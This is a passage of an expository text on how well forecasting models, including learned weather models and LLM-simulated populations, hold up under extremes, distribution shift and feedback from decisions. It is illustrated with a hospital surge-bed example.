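Weather researchers can test extrapolation directly by deleting the worst storms from a model's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, a learned weather model that outsiders can train, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* Gray swans are events that are physically possible but too rare to appear in the records.

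Sun and colleagues prepared five versions of the weather record for 1979 to 2015. The first was complete. The second left out every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. The third, a control, lost the same amount of data at random but kept those storms. The fourth lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific, and the fifth only in the North Atlantic. The team trained five models on each version and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

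The forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 were typical. The five models trained on the complete record made 255 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and nearly all of them reached Category 5. The models trained without strong cyclones all predicted that Lee would first weaken, and their storms never got much stronger than the strongest in their training data. The smaller amount of data did not cause this, because nearly all the control models' forecasts also reached Category 5. Across the 20 cyclones, when a forecast started from a storm that was already stronger than any in the training data, the models trained without strong cyclones typically predicted that it would weaken.

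Their scores for global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks were about as good as the other models', so a buyer who looked only at these scores would have had no reason to worry. The forecasts of Lee would not have revealed the problem either, because 255 of them were wrong in the same way.

The models trained without strong storms from just one ocean did better. Those trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted that storms there would intensify, and for three of the 13 test storms they did about as well as the models trained on everything. They had apparently learned from similar storms elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, which every training set contained, did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them. By analogy, a health authority that has never had a severe outbreak might learn from another region's outbreak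 of the same disease, but less from a heatwave that filled as many hospital beds.

Sun and colleagues tested one model on one kind of event. They expect other learned weather models to have the same limit, but they call this speculation. Newer models forecast cyclones better. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three probabilistic models on 178 cyclones. For about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could score from 2025, the best model, FGN, gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than Europe's physics-based ensemble did. FGN still underestimated peak winds, and its ensemble had calibration errors. Since nobody removed strong storms from its training data, these results don't show whether it could forecast storms stronger than those it was trained on.

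*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the learned model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse than them on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Local weather records are broken far more often than Category 5 cyclones occur. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first released in August 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a point on land went beyond anything in the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. They compared the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the European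 Centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

Across all weather, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but HRES was better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The results for 2018 were similar. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if something capped their forecasts near the old extreme. They also tended to be wrong about the same events, so averaging the three models would not have fixed the problem.

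Testing only on days when a record was broken has a known flaw, called the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicted record heat every day would look excellent on those days. To address this, Zhang and colleagues added tests that also count false alarms, and HRES again did better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison was between different kinds of forecast. Because they learn from squared error, those models forecast averages, which are milder than the extremes. HRES is a single simulated outcome, which can be extreme. Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, using records of land temperature in 2022:

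| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | Baseline | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen, the operational GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

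The physics-based ensemble forecast too few records, and the statistical correction made it forecast too many. The learned ensembles came close to the right number.

Both studies can be right, because one tested single forecasts and the other tested probabilities. The newer result is more relevant to anyone who acts on a probability, as the health authority does. However, it covers only heat in one year, and Wessel and colleagues say it does not rule out limits beyond the training range. A local record may also fall within a global model's training range, because temperatures that would break London's record have already occurred in southern Spain. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's 2024 rainfall well, although the city had no record of anything like it. They suggest that the model may have learned from similar extremes elsewhere, so a storm stronger than any in the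 training data is a harder test.

Wessel and colleagues also found that changing the data used to judge the models can reverse their ranking. They used two of the European Centre's reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contains 795,818 heat records and the other, ERA5, contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Judged by the first, which their developers had used to fine-tune them, the learned ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble. Judged by ERA5, they were worse at predicting records three days ahead but better at three and a half days. Judged by readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models did better at both lead times, by 10 and 19 per cent for WeatherNext 2. Similarly, if hospitals change their definition of an intensive-care patient, the better of two surge-bed models could become the worse one even though neither model has changed.

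### Routes through Manhattan

Testing a model in states that nobody would normally reach can expose faults that ordinary use hides. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models saw only these directions, not the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Nearly 100 per cent of the turns they predicted were legal, and they usually found the shortest route between two points.

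Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that each model's predictions implied. The maps bore little resemblance to Manhattan and contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. The models' performance broke down when detours forced them off their usual routes.

A model can predict single steps well and still misrepresent the system. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that has no model of the game and picks a column at random, regardless of what is on the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of situations because the columns are rarely full.

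Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer sequences in two ways. If two routes end at the same intersection, a model should accept the same onward journeys from both. If they end at different intersections, it should recognise which journeys are possible from only one of them. Both tests assume a fixed set of states and exact rules, which a hospital doesn't have. The authority could still adapt the first test by giving the model two versions of the same week, with the hospitals' reports in a different order, and checking that the forecast doesn't change. It could also give the model a detour, such as a week with postponed operations and few admissions, and ask experienced staff whether the resulting forecasts make sense.

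### What robustness implies about causes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a system that adapts well to enough shifts must have learned the causes at work in its environment. The shifts are local interventions, each of which changes one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value. They also include mixtures of these interventions, each happening with a stated probability.

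Call a shift $\sigma$ and the system's decision rule after it $\pi_\sigma$. Suppose that for every mixture of local interventions, the expected benefit $U$ falls short of the best possible by at most $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

Someone who knows all these decision rules can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. The error in its probabilities is at most $g(\delta)$, which is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows linearly for small $\delta$. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find good decisions after a known shift.

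The proof works by finding the point at which the best decision changes. Suppose the probability of overload in a week with a severe outbreak is 0.6, and an ideal decision-maker opens the surge beds when the probability of overload exceeds 0.2. Now suppose that in severe weeks someone prevents any overload with probability $1-r$ and does nothing with probability $r$. The probability of overload is then $0.6r$, so the decision-maker opens the beds only when $r$ exceeds one third. An observer who knows only the threshold of 0.2 and the switch at one third can work out that the risk in a severe week without intervention is $0.2/(1/3) = 0.6$. Repeating this with other interventions reveals the remaining probabilities and which variables affect which.

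The theorem assumes that the best decision varies with the state of the environment, since otherwise a system could do well without learning anything about it. It also assumes that the variables include every common cause, though the system need not observe them all. It does not cover a few finely tuned environments in which a cause never affects the expected benefit. The most important assumption for an institution is that the decision does not influence the environment. Opening surge beds meets this condition, but postponing operations does not, and neither does any plan in which one week's action affects the next week's patients.

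A good record after a few shifts therefore doesn't prove that a trained model has learned causes, because the theorem applies only to systems that make near-optimal decisions across a very large set of shifts, including many that no one could try. The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce such a system, or that an auditor could find a causal model by looking inside it. It does imply that if the authority's records aren't enough to determine what causes what, no amount of training on them can guarantee good decisions after every such shift. A vendor who promises robustness from past records alone should be able to say which causal assumptions that promise relies on.

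### Stress tests, disagreement and novelty

The authority can copy the cyclone experiment by removing its two worst winters from the records, refitting the model and testing it on those winters. As a control, it puts them back, removes two ordinary winters instead, then refits the model and tests it on the same worst winters. If the forecasts for the worst winters get much worse only when those winters are missing from training, the model can't extrapolate to them. Each of the 25 FourCastNet models took about a week to train on four processors, but a ridge regression takes less than a second. The test covers only conditions that have already occurred, so passing it doesn't guarantee good forecasts for a winter worse than any on record.

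While using a model, staff can watch for disagreement within an ensemble. Alet and colleagues train several networks from different random starting points, so that differences between them reflect uncertainty due to limited data. They also produce up to 1,000 forecasts at a time, which capture rare events better than the usual 50. But agreement within an ensemble is not enough reason to trust a forecast, as the forecasts of Hurricane Lee showed.

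Novelty scores measure how far new inputs lie from the training data. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of past inputs and $\Sigma$ records how they vary together. Suppose positive tests and admissions have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, $d$ is 1.5, which is unremarkable. If admissions are 1.5 above average and tests are 1.5 below, $d$ is 6.7. Each number is within its usual range, but the combination is very strange. It could mean that testing has collapsed or that a more severe variant has arrived.

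Choosing what counts as novel is difficult. Zhang and colleagues treat a case as outside the training data if any single variable exceeds its past range, and this rule would miss the strange week. A stricter rule would flag every case that is not a weighted average of past ones, but with many variables that is almost every new case. Novelty is also an unreliable sign of error. The models trained without strong Pacific cyclones handled some unfamiliar storms, and a new variant can make a forecast wrong in a week when every input looks normal.

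### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a range with a guarantee. The authority sets aside 99 weeks of data that it didn't use for training and records how far each forecast was from the outcome. It then takes the 90th smallest of these errors. If that error is 12 patients and next week's forecast is 95, the range is 83 to 107.

The guarantee requires the new week to be exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that any order of the 100 weeks would have been equally likely. The new week's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90 per cent. This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model gives wide ranges. With $n$ old weeks and a range that should miss a share $\alpha$ of outcomes, the authority takes the old error with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from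 the smallest.

For the surge beds, an upper limit is more useful than a range. The authority can subtract each of the 99 forecasts from its outcome and take the 80th smallest difference. If that difference is 6 patients, a forecast of 95 gives an upper limit of 101. Under the same assumption, the number of patients exceeds this limit at most 20 per cent of the time. The limit is above the 100 normal beds, so the authority should open the surge beds.

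The coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability, so it no longer holds when the distribution shifts. Even without a shift, the guarantee is only an average over all weeks. If 80 per cent of weeks are quiet and the rest are surges, ranges that cover 97.5 per cent of outcomes in quiet weeks but only 60 per cent in surges have an overall coverage of exactly 90 per cent.

An adaptive version adjusts the ranges as results come in. Let $\alpha_t$ be the share of misses that the range for week $t$ allows, and let $m_t$ be 1 if the outcome falls outside the range and 0 if not. After each week,

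$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(0.1 - m_t)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers $\alpha$ and so widens the next range, and a hit narrows it slightly. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the range becomes infinite, and if it exceeds 1, the range is empty. Adding up the adjustments over $T$ weeks, starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t - 0.1\right| \le \frac{0.9 + \eta}{\eta\, T}$$

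This limit holds under any shift, but it takes a long time to become useful. With $\eta = 0.02$, the limit is 88 percentage points after a year, which is almost no constraint, and 9 points after ten years. With $\eta = 0.1$, the limits are 19 and 2 points, but two misses in a row at the start would push $\alpha$ to −0.08. The forecast range would then run from no patients to infinitely many. This would be a fair sign that the model is no longer helping, but the authority could not use it to decide whether to call in nurses.

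### How long an alarm takes

Staff can also keep the ranges fixed and count the misses. Suppose a model's 90 per cent ranges start to cover only 70 per cent of outcomes. If weeks are independent, the chance of at least five misses in 20 weeks is

$$P(X \ge 5) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{20}{k} q^k (1-q)^{20-k}$$

where $q$ is the chance of a miss in any one week. For $q = 0.3$ the result is 76 per cent, and for $q = 0.1$, when nothing has changed, it is 4 per cent. The authority can trade one kind of mistake for the other:

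| Misses in 20 weeks that trigger the alarm | Chance of an alarm when nothing has changed | Chance of an alarm when coverage has fallen to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 13% | 89% |
| 5 or more | 4% | 76% |
| 6 or more | 1% | 58% |

With a threshold of five and separate 20-week periods, a false alarm would occur about once in nine years. The real rate would be higher because one epidemic can cause forecast errors in the same direction for several weeks. It would also rise if staff checked the latest 20 weeks every Monday.

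The alarm works better if it counts only weeks with more patients than the range allowed, which are the authority's main worry. These should happen 5 per cent of the time, but the rate rises to 25 per cent if all the extra misses are of this kind. An alarm set at four or more such weeks would then have a 77 per cent chance of going off, compared with less than 2 per cent if the rate were still 5 per cent.

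Adaptive ranges can keep this alarm from going off when there is a problem, because they widen until the misses return to about 10 per cent. An authority that uses them should also track their width, or keep a fixed set of ranges for monitoring.

All these alarms are slow. After coverage falls to 70 per cent, the fifth miss comes about 17 weeks later on average, when most of the winter is over. Novelty scores and direct checks on the data can react on the first Monday, but they miss changes that leave the inputs looking normal. An institution that can check only one outcome a year would need 20 years to collect 20 results. As with rare overloads, it can learn sooner by also scoring the model's forecasts of a number it observes every week.

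## Modelling people who react to the decision

The authority's alarms are meant to detect changes from outside, such as a new variant. But a forecast about people can change the outcome it predicts. If the authority warns that hospitals will be full next week, some patients will put off a visit and others will hurry in while there is still room.

### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticised the way governments used statistical models of the economy. Economists fitted equations to past behaviour, then used them to predict the effects of changing a tax rate or the growth of the money supply. Lucas objected that the equations describe the choices people made under the old rules. People base their choices partly on what they expect the government to do, so changing the rules changes the equations too.

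One of Lucas's examples was that unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher. A government might try to lower unemployment by keeping inflation permanently high, but workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices. Unemployment would then return to its old level. Lucas accepted that the models could forecast well in the short term, but he objected to using them to compare policies.

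The same thing could happen with surge beds. In the authority's records, opening them in a severe week cut the risk of overload from 60 to 30 per cent. Suppose hospitals never knew beforehand whether the beds would open, so they postponed some planned operations as a precaution. If the authority promises to open the beds in every severe week, hospitals can stop postponing operations, and the risk might fall only to 45 per cent. Opening the beds would then avert 1.5 million in losses each severe week, compared with 3 million when openings were unannounced, and would cost 2 million. The promise could still be worthwhile if the board also counts the benefit of the extra operations.

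A trial that decided each week's opening by coin toss would miss this effect, because hospitals couldn't count on the opening. To measure it, the authority would have to announce the promise in some regions before others. Economists often try to avoid the problem by modelling people's goals and expectations, which may stay the same when the rules change. This works only if the assumed goals are right.

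### Stable forecasts and good ones

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when an institution acts on that model. Let $\ell(Z;\theta)$ be the model's loss on a case $Z$. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model's own use produces:

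$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its use produces would return the same model:

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A stable model can still lead to bad results. Suppose the bank charges a high rate whenever the predicted risk of default is above 10 per cent, and that a group of borrowers defaults 15 per cent of the time at the high rate and 5 per cent at the low one. The bank charges them the high rate if it uses a model that predicts 15 per cent, and the low rate if it uses one that predicts 5 per cent, so either prediction comes true. Both models are stable and perfectly calibrated, but three times as many borrowers default under the first.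 A bank using the first model would discover this only by offering some of these borrowers the low rate.

Even the optimal model may not be the one an institution wants. Perdomo and colleagues also give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 per cent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. The stable forecast is 75 per cent, and the coin then lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The optimal forecast is 83 per cent, but the coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time. The optimal forecast still has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188, because the exaggeration makes the outcome more predictable. If the outcome were an overload, a forecast that made overloads more likely could score better. An institution should therefore choose between models by comparing the consequences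 of using them.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model under certain conditions. The main condition is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. The loss function must also be smooth and strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a minimum amount. In the coin example, a forecast that starts at 70 per cent moves to 74, then 74.8, and approaches 75. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that the two can be far apart in general, and give methods for minimising the performative risk directly. A review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), describes a form of retraining that prevents large changes from one version to the next. This can help a model settle but doesn't ensure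 that the resulting model is good.

### The retraining loop

The authority's 0.2 threshold breaks the main condition, because a tiny change in the forecast can switch the beds from closed to open. Suppose that in weeks of high demand, overloads occur 40 per cent of the time with the surge beds closed and 15 per cent with them open. Each year the authority retrains its model on the previous year's outcomes, and the model does not take the beds into account:

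| Year | Forecast for high-demand weeks | Surge beds | Weeks with an overload | Forecast after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Open | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | Closed | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Open | 15% | 15% |

The loop never ends because no forecast is stable. Any forecast above 20 per cent leads to overloads in 15 per cent of weeks, and any forecast below 20 per cent leads to overloads in 40 per cent. With the costs used so far, a high-demand week costs an average of 3.5 million with the beds open and 4 million with them closed. The authority is therefore wrong every second year.

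Retraining on all past years makes the fault harder to see. As weeks with open beds accumulate in the records, the forecast falls to 20 per cent and then hovers there. The authority then opens the beds in 80 per cent of high-demand weeks, and overloads occur in $0.8 \times 15 + 0.2 \times 40 = 20$ per cent of those weeks. The forecast is now perfectly calibrated, but the authority still loses an average of half a million each time it keeps the beds closed.

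Recording whether the beds were open breaks the loop. The model then estimates two risks for a high-demand week, 15 per cent with the beds open and 40 per cent with them closed. Opening them averts an average loss of $10 \times (0.40 - 0.15) = 2.5$ million and costs 2 million, so the authority opens them. The next year's outcomes match the 15 per cent figure and leave the 40 per cent figure unchanged, so the decision stays the same. This works only if the difference between the two figures is caused by the beds and not by confounding.

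However, if the authority opens the beds in every high-demand week, it stops learning what happens when they are closed, and the 40 per cent figure will slowly go out of date. Keeping the beds closed in a randomly chosen tenth of these weeks would keep the figure current, at an average cost of 50,000 per high-demand week. A board that refused to do this could still learn something from weeks when a staffing problem unrelated to demand kept the beds closed.

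Recording the official decision may not be enough if people choose how far to follow it. In the framework that Memon and colleagues propose for epidemics, a measure first changes people's behaviour, and their behaviour then changes how the disease spreads:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t) \approx P\big(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, \eta(x_t^{\text{beh}}, a_t)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the true state of the epidemic, $a_t$ is the measure, $x_t^{\text{beh}}$ includes compliance and risk perception, and $\eta$ is the population's response. A separate part of the framework describes how the measure changes the data, for example by changing who gets tested. Memon and colleagues illustrate the danger with simulated epidemics in which people exaggerate their mask-wearing and vaccination. The authorities then overestimate compliance and respond too weakly or too late. The more people misreport, the longer it takes until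 each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other.

### Sellers who accept the offers that are too high

People can also react to a model by choosing when to deal with its owner. Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018. It used software to estimate what each house would sell for, made the homeowner an offer, and renovated and resold the houses it bought. In November 2021, Zillow announced that it was closing the business. It had written down the value of its houses by about 304 million dollars in one quarter, and it planned to cut about 25% of its staff.

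A buyer like this can lose money even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose houses are worth 300,000 dollars each, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 15,000. If the company offers its estimate and owners accept only offers above the true value, it will overpay by an average of about 12,000 on the houses it buys. If it cut every offer by 12,000, only about a fifth of owners would accept, and it would still overpay them by an average of about 8,500, because they would accept only the offers based on the largest overestimates.

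The business can work if owners value a quick sale. If they will take 15,000 less than the house is worth, the company can cut its offers by 12,000 and buy at about 1,900 below value on average, before its own costs. A backtest on all houses would not show the difference between these cases, because it would include houses whose owners would have refused the offer.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, attributed the closure to house prices being far more unpredictable than the company had expected, and said that expanding further would make its earnings and balance sheet too volatile. Outsiders have offered other explanations. A year earlier, the economists Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru had argued in *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (2020) that companies of this kind are exposed to adverse selection, because owners know things about their houses that the software does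 not capture. The Wall Street Journal reported after the closure that Zillow had also raised its offers to catch up with its rival Opendoor.

Zillow may have overpaid for houses because its market forecast was wrong, because owners were more likely to accept offers that were too high, or both. The overpayment alone doesn't show how much each contributed. One test would be to compare Zillow's estimates with later sale prices, both for houses it bought and for houses whose owners refused its offer and sold to someone else. If the estimates were too high for both groups, the market forecast was wrong. If they were too high only for the houses Zillow bought, the cause was selection by the owners. A public body that buys services at prices set by a model can run the same test.

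### Populations simulated by language models

Some researchers hope to predict reactions by asking simulated people. The simplest method, which Argyle and colleagues introduced in 2023, is to give a language model a short description of a real respondent and ask it to answer as that person would. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) uses language models this way to predict how tenants respond to energy measures. Developers can also give the model an interview with the person or their earlier answers, or fine-tune it on other people's responses.

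Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested these methods on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, and played games for real money. Two weeks later they did it all again. In the 2024 version of the study, simulations based on the interviews were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants' own repeated answers. The current version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, reports these results for the survey:

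| Source of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation without fine-tuning predicts participants' answers 92 per cent as accurately as the participants repeat them. This ratio overstates its performance, because always choosing the most common answer would score 75 per cent. The simulation closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency, while a simulation given only demographic details closes almost none of it. In the games with real money, the interviews and survey answers did not help,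 and no simulation without fine-tuning beat predicting the average choice.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) simulated people who had already answered more than 500 questions, then put both the people and their simulations through 19 new studies measuring 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answer and the simulated one averaged 0.20. On a scale where random answers scored 0.63, the full simulations scored 0.748 and simulations based on demographic details alone scored 0.746. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) also argues that richer descriptions fail to reproduce individuals.

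Differences in what the two teams asked about help reconcile their results. Park and colleagues mostly predicted answers about politics, religion and family, which an interview or another survey answer may reveal indirectly. They removed overlapping questions, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one survey question in ten. Many of the studies by Peng and colleagues were new and concerned topics such as hiring software and luxury goods. A public body that wants to predict how people will react to an untried measure faces the same kind of problem as Peng and colleagues.

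A government may not need to predict individuals if it can predict averages. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the simulated average was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the real one, about as accurate as asking ten people chosen at random. The simulated answers also varied too little for 154 of the 164 outcomes. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), the distribution of simulated answers to new questions of a familiar kind was off by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for an ordinary statistical model based on demographic data. The simulation also got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time, against 76.8 per cent for the statistical model. These gains are modest, and the statistical model is much easier to check.

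The average answer from simulated people can be far from that of real people on the questions a health authority would ask. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found that, on some questions, simulated people distrusted the health care system much less than real people did, by as much as 1.4 standard deviations. An authority that used them to plan a vaccination campaign might greatly overestimate turnout.

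The strongest evidence for simulation comes from predicting treatment effects, the changes that an experiment's treatments cause. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4 simulate the participants under each condition. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the 476 real ones, and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. A later version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It notes that many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have remembered their results. According to the economist Steve Bickley, this version appeared in Nature.

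A high correlation shows that simulated experiments can pick out the larger effects, but the sizes may still be badly wrong. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments and found a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects. But the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times too large when the simulations used interviews and survey answers, and 8.2 times too large when they used only demographic details. In one experiment the real effect was close to zero, but the demographic simulations showed a significant positive effect and the survey-based ones a significant negative one. If a simulated leaflet appeared to prevent 1,000 emergency visits, the true number might be closer to 200. A health authority could use simulations to decide which of ten leaflets to test first, but not whether any is worth printing.

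Critics also doubt that a simulated experiment isolates the effect of the treatment. Changing one detail of a prompt, such as a price, may also change the language model's implicit assumptions about the shop, the product or the customer. The full title of *The Illusion of Intervention* makes this objection by calling such an experiment "an Observational Study". *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that realistic answers don't establish that a model predicts effects correctly. Similarly, a calibrated surge-bed forecast doesn't establish the effect of opening the beds. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) cites a September 2026 Pew Research Center article titled *Can AI stand in for human survey-takers? Not really*.

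Supporters accept many of these faults but expect them to shrink. The researcher Jacy Anthis conceded that simulated answers are often biased, sycophantic or too uniform and transfer poorly to new settings, but thought another year of concentrated work could improve them substantially (Stanford University, 2025). The latest results from Park and colleagues partly support him, since interviews and survey answers together roughly halved seven of the eight distortions they measured. The eighth, a tendency to choose more rationally than people do, did not improve. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* takes a middle position, proposing simulated responses as a supplement to real participants in an experiment. This is the safest use for an institution, because the real responses can expose errors in the simulated ones.

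### Advice in a simulated civilisation

Simulated respondents answer one at a time and don't react to each other. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a setting where several players do react to each other, the open-source strategy game Freeciv, in which civilisations found cities, trade, form alliances and go to war. The benchmark has 475 game worlds, each with three to ten civilisations run by the game's built-in software. The language models read reports of a game so far and answer questions that require them to forecast what will happen, infer hidden facts such as how aggressive a civilisation is, or predict the effect of an intervention.

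To find the true effect of an intervention, Li and colleagues load a saved game, make a change such as removing gold from a treasury, and let the game run on. They compare the result with a run from the same point without the change. They also make a placebo change, which should have almost no effect. The accuracy of the predicted effects $\hat d$ against the real ones $d$ is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum|\hat d - d|}{\sum|d|}$$

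A model that predicts no effect scores zero. If a civilisation loses four cities' worth of output and the model predicts a loss of ten, the score is −0.5. All eleven language models in the main test scored below zero, although most predicted the direction of effects better than chance. They generally overestimated the size of effects, and many changed their forecasts about as much for a placebo as for a real intervention. Simulated survey respondents also showed effects in the right order but far too large.

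Li and colleagues then tested whether advice from these models improved play. One language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, played 150 turns in each of 76 worlds. Without an adviser it scored 157.5 points on average. It scored 6.5 points more with forecasts and advice from a second copy of itself (95 per cent confidence interval −4.2 to 17.3) and 3.3 points more with advice from Kimi K3 (−8.5 to 15.1). Both intervals include zero, so the advice may have made no difference.

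A second experiment compared four advisers at single decision points in 36 worlds. The player revised its plan either alone or with advice, and the researchers ran each plan four times for 20 turns. The middle columns give each adviser's benchmark results as a percentage of the estimated ceiling:

| Adviser | Forecasting | Hidden facts | Interventions | Points gained from advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
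| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 | −2.70 to 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | +1.28 | −0.47 to 3.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | +1.40 | −0.26 to 3.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | +0.19 | −1.38 to 1.69 |

The best forecaster gave the least useful advice, while the advisers ranked in the same order on hidden facts as on advice. With four advisers, any one measure would match the advice ranking by chance one time in 24, and there are three such measures. All four intervals also include zero. The direct comparison between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 gives stronger evidence, with a difference of 1.94 points and an interval from 0.55 to 3.54, though it is one of several comparisons that Li and colleagues made.

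Two games suggest why the quality of a model's forecasts and the quality of its advice can differ. In one, the player had decided to abandon two undefended cities because a calculator gave a 100 per cent chance of losing them. Claude Opus 5 pointed out that this was the chance of losing them if an enemy attacked, and that an attack was far from certain. The player moved one defender, bought another and kept an average of 3.75 cities instead of 1.75. But Opus 5 had forecast that the original plan would score between 132 and 174 points, and it scored between 83 and 111. In the other game, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly put the risk of losing a city at only 7 per cent but still recommended higher taxes and more walls. No city fell under either plan, and the precautions lowered the score by 8 points. Li and colleagues picked both games afterwards as illustrations, so the games don't show how often this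 happens.

The advisers were more useful for suggesting plans than for choosing between them. When the researchers added the advisers' plans to the player's own and picked the best by running them all, the score rose by 2.36 points, with an interval from 0.80 to 4.19. Picking a plan by an adviser's forecasts alone did not clearly raise the score. An institution could ask a language model for options that its staff had missed, then test them without relying on the model's forecasts alone.

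The game can't show whether such advice would help a government, because it has one agreed score and researchers can return to a saved turn and try again. Li and colleagues had to alter the code before some character traits had much effect on behaviour, and they state that good results in the benchmark do not validate recommendations for human societies. The built-in civilisations also follow fixed decision rules, so they respond to an attack or a shortage of gold but don't change how they decide when a rival gets a new adviser. Hospitals do change how they decide when they come to rely on surge beds, and the benchmark does not test whether a model can predict that.

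## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

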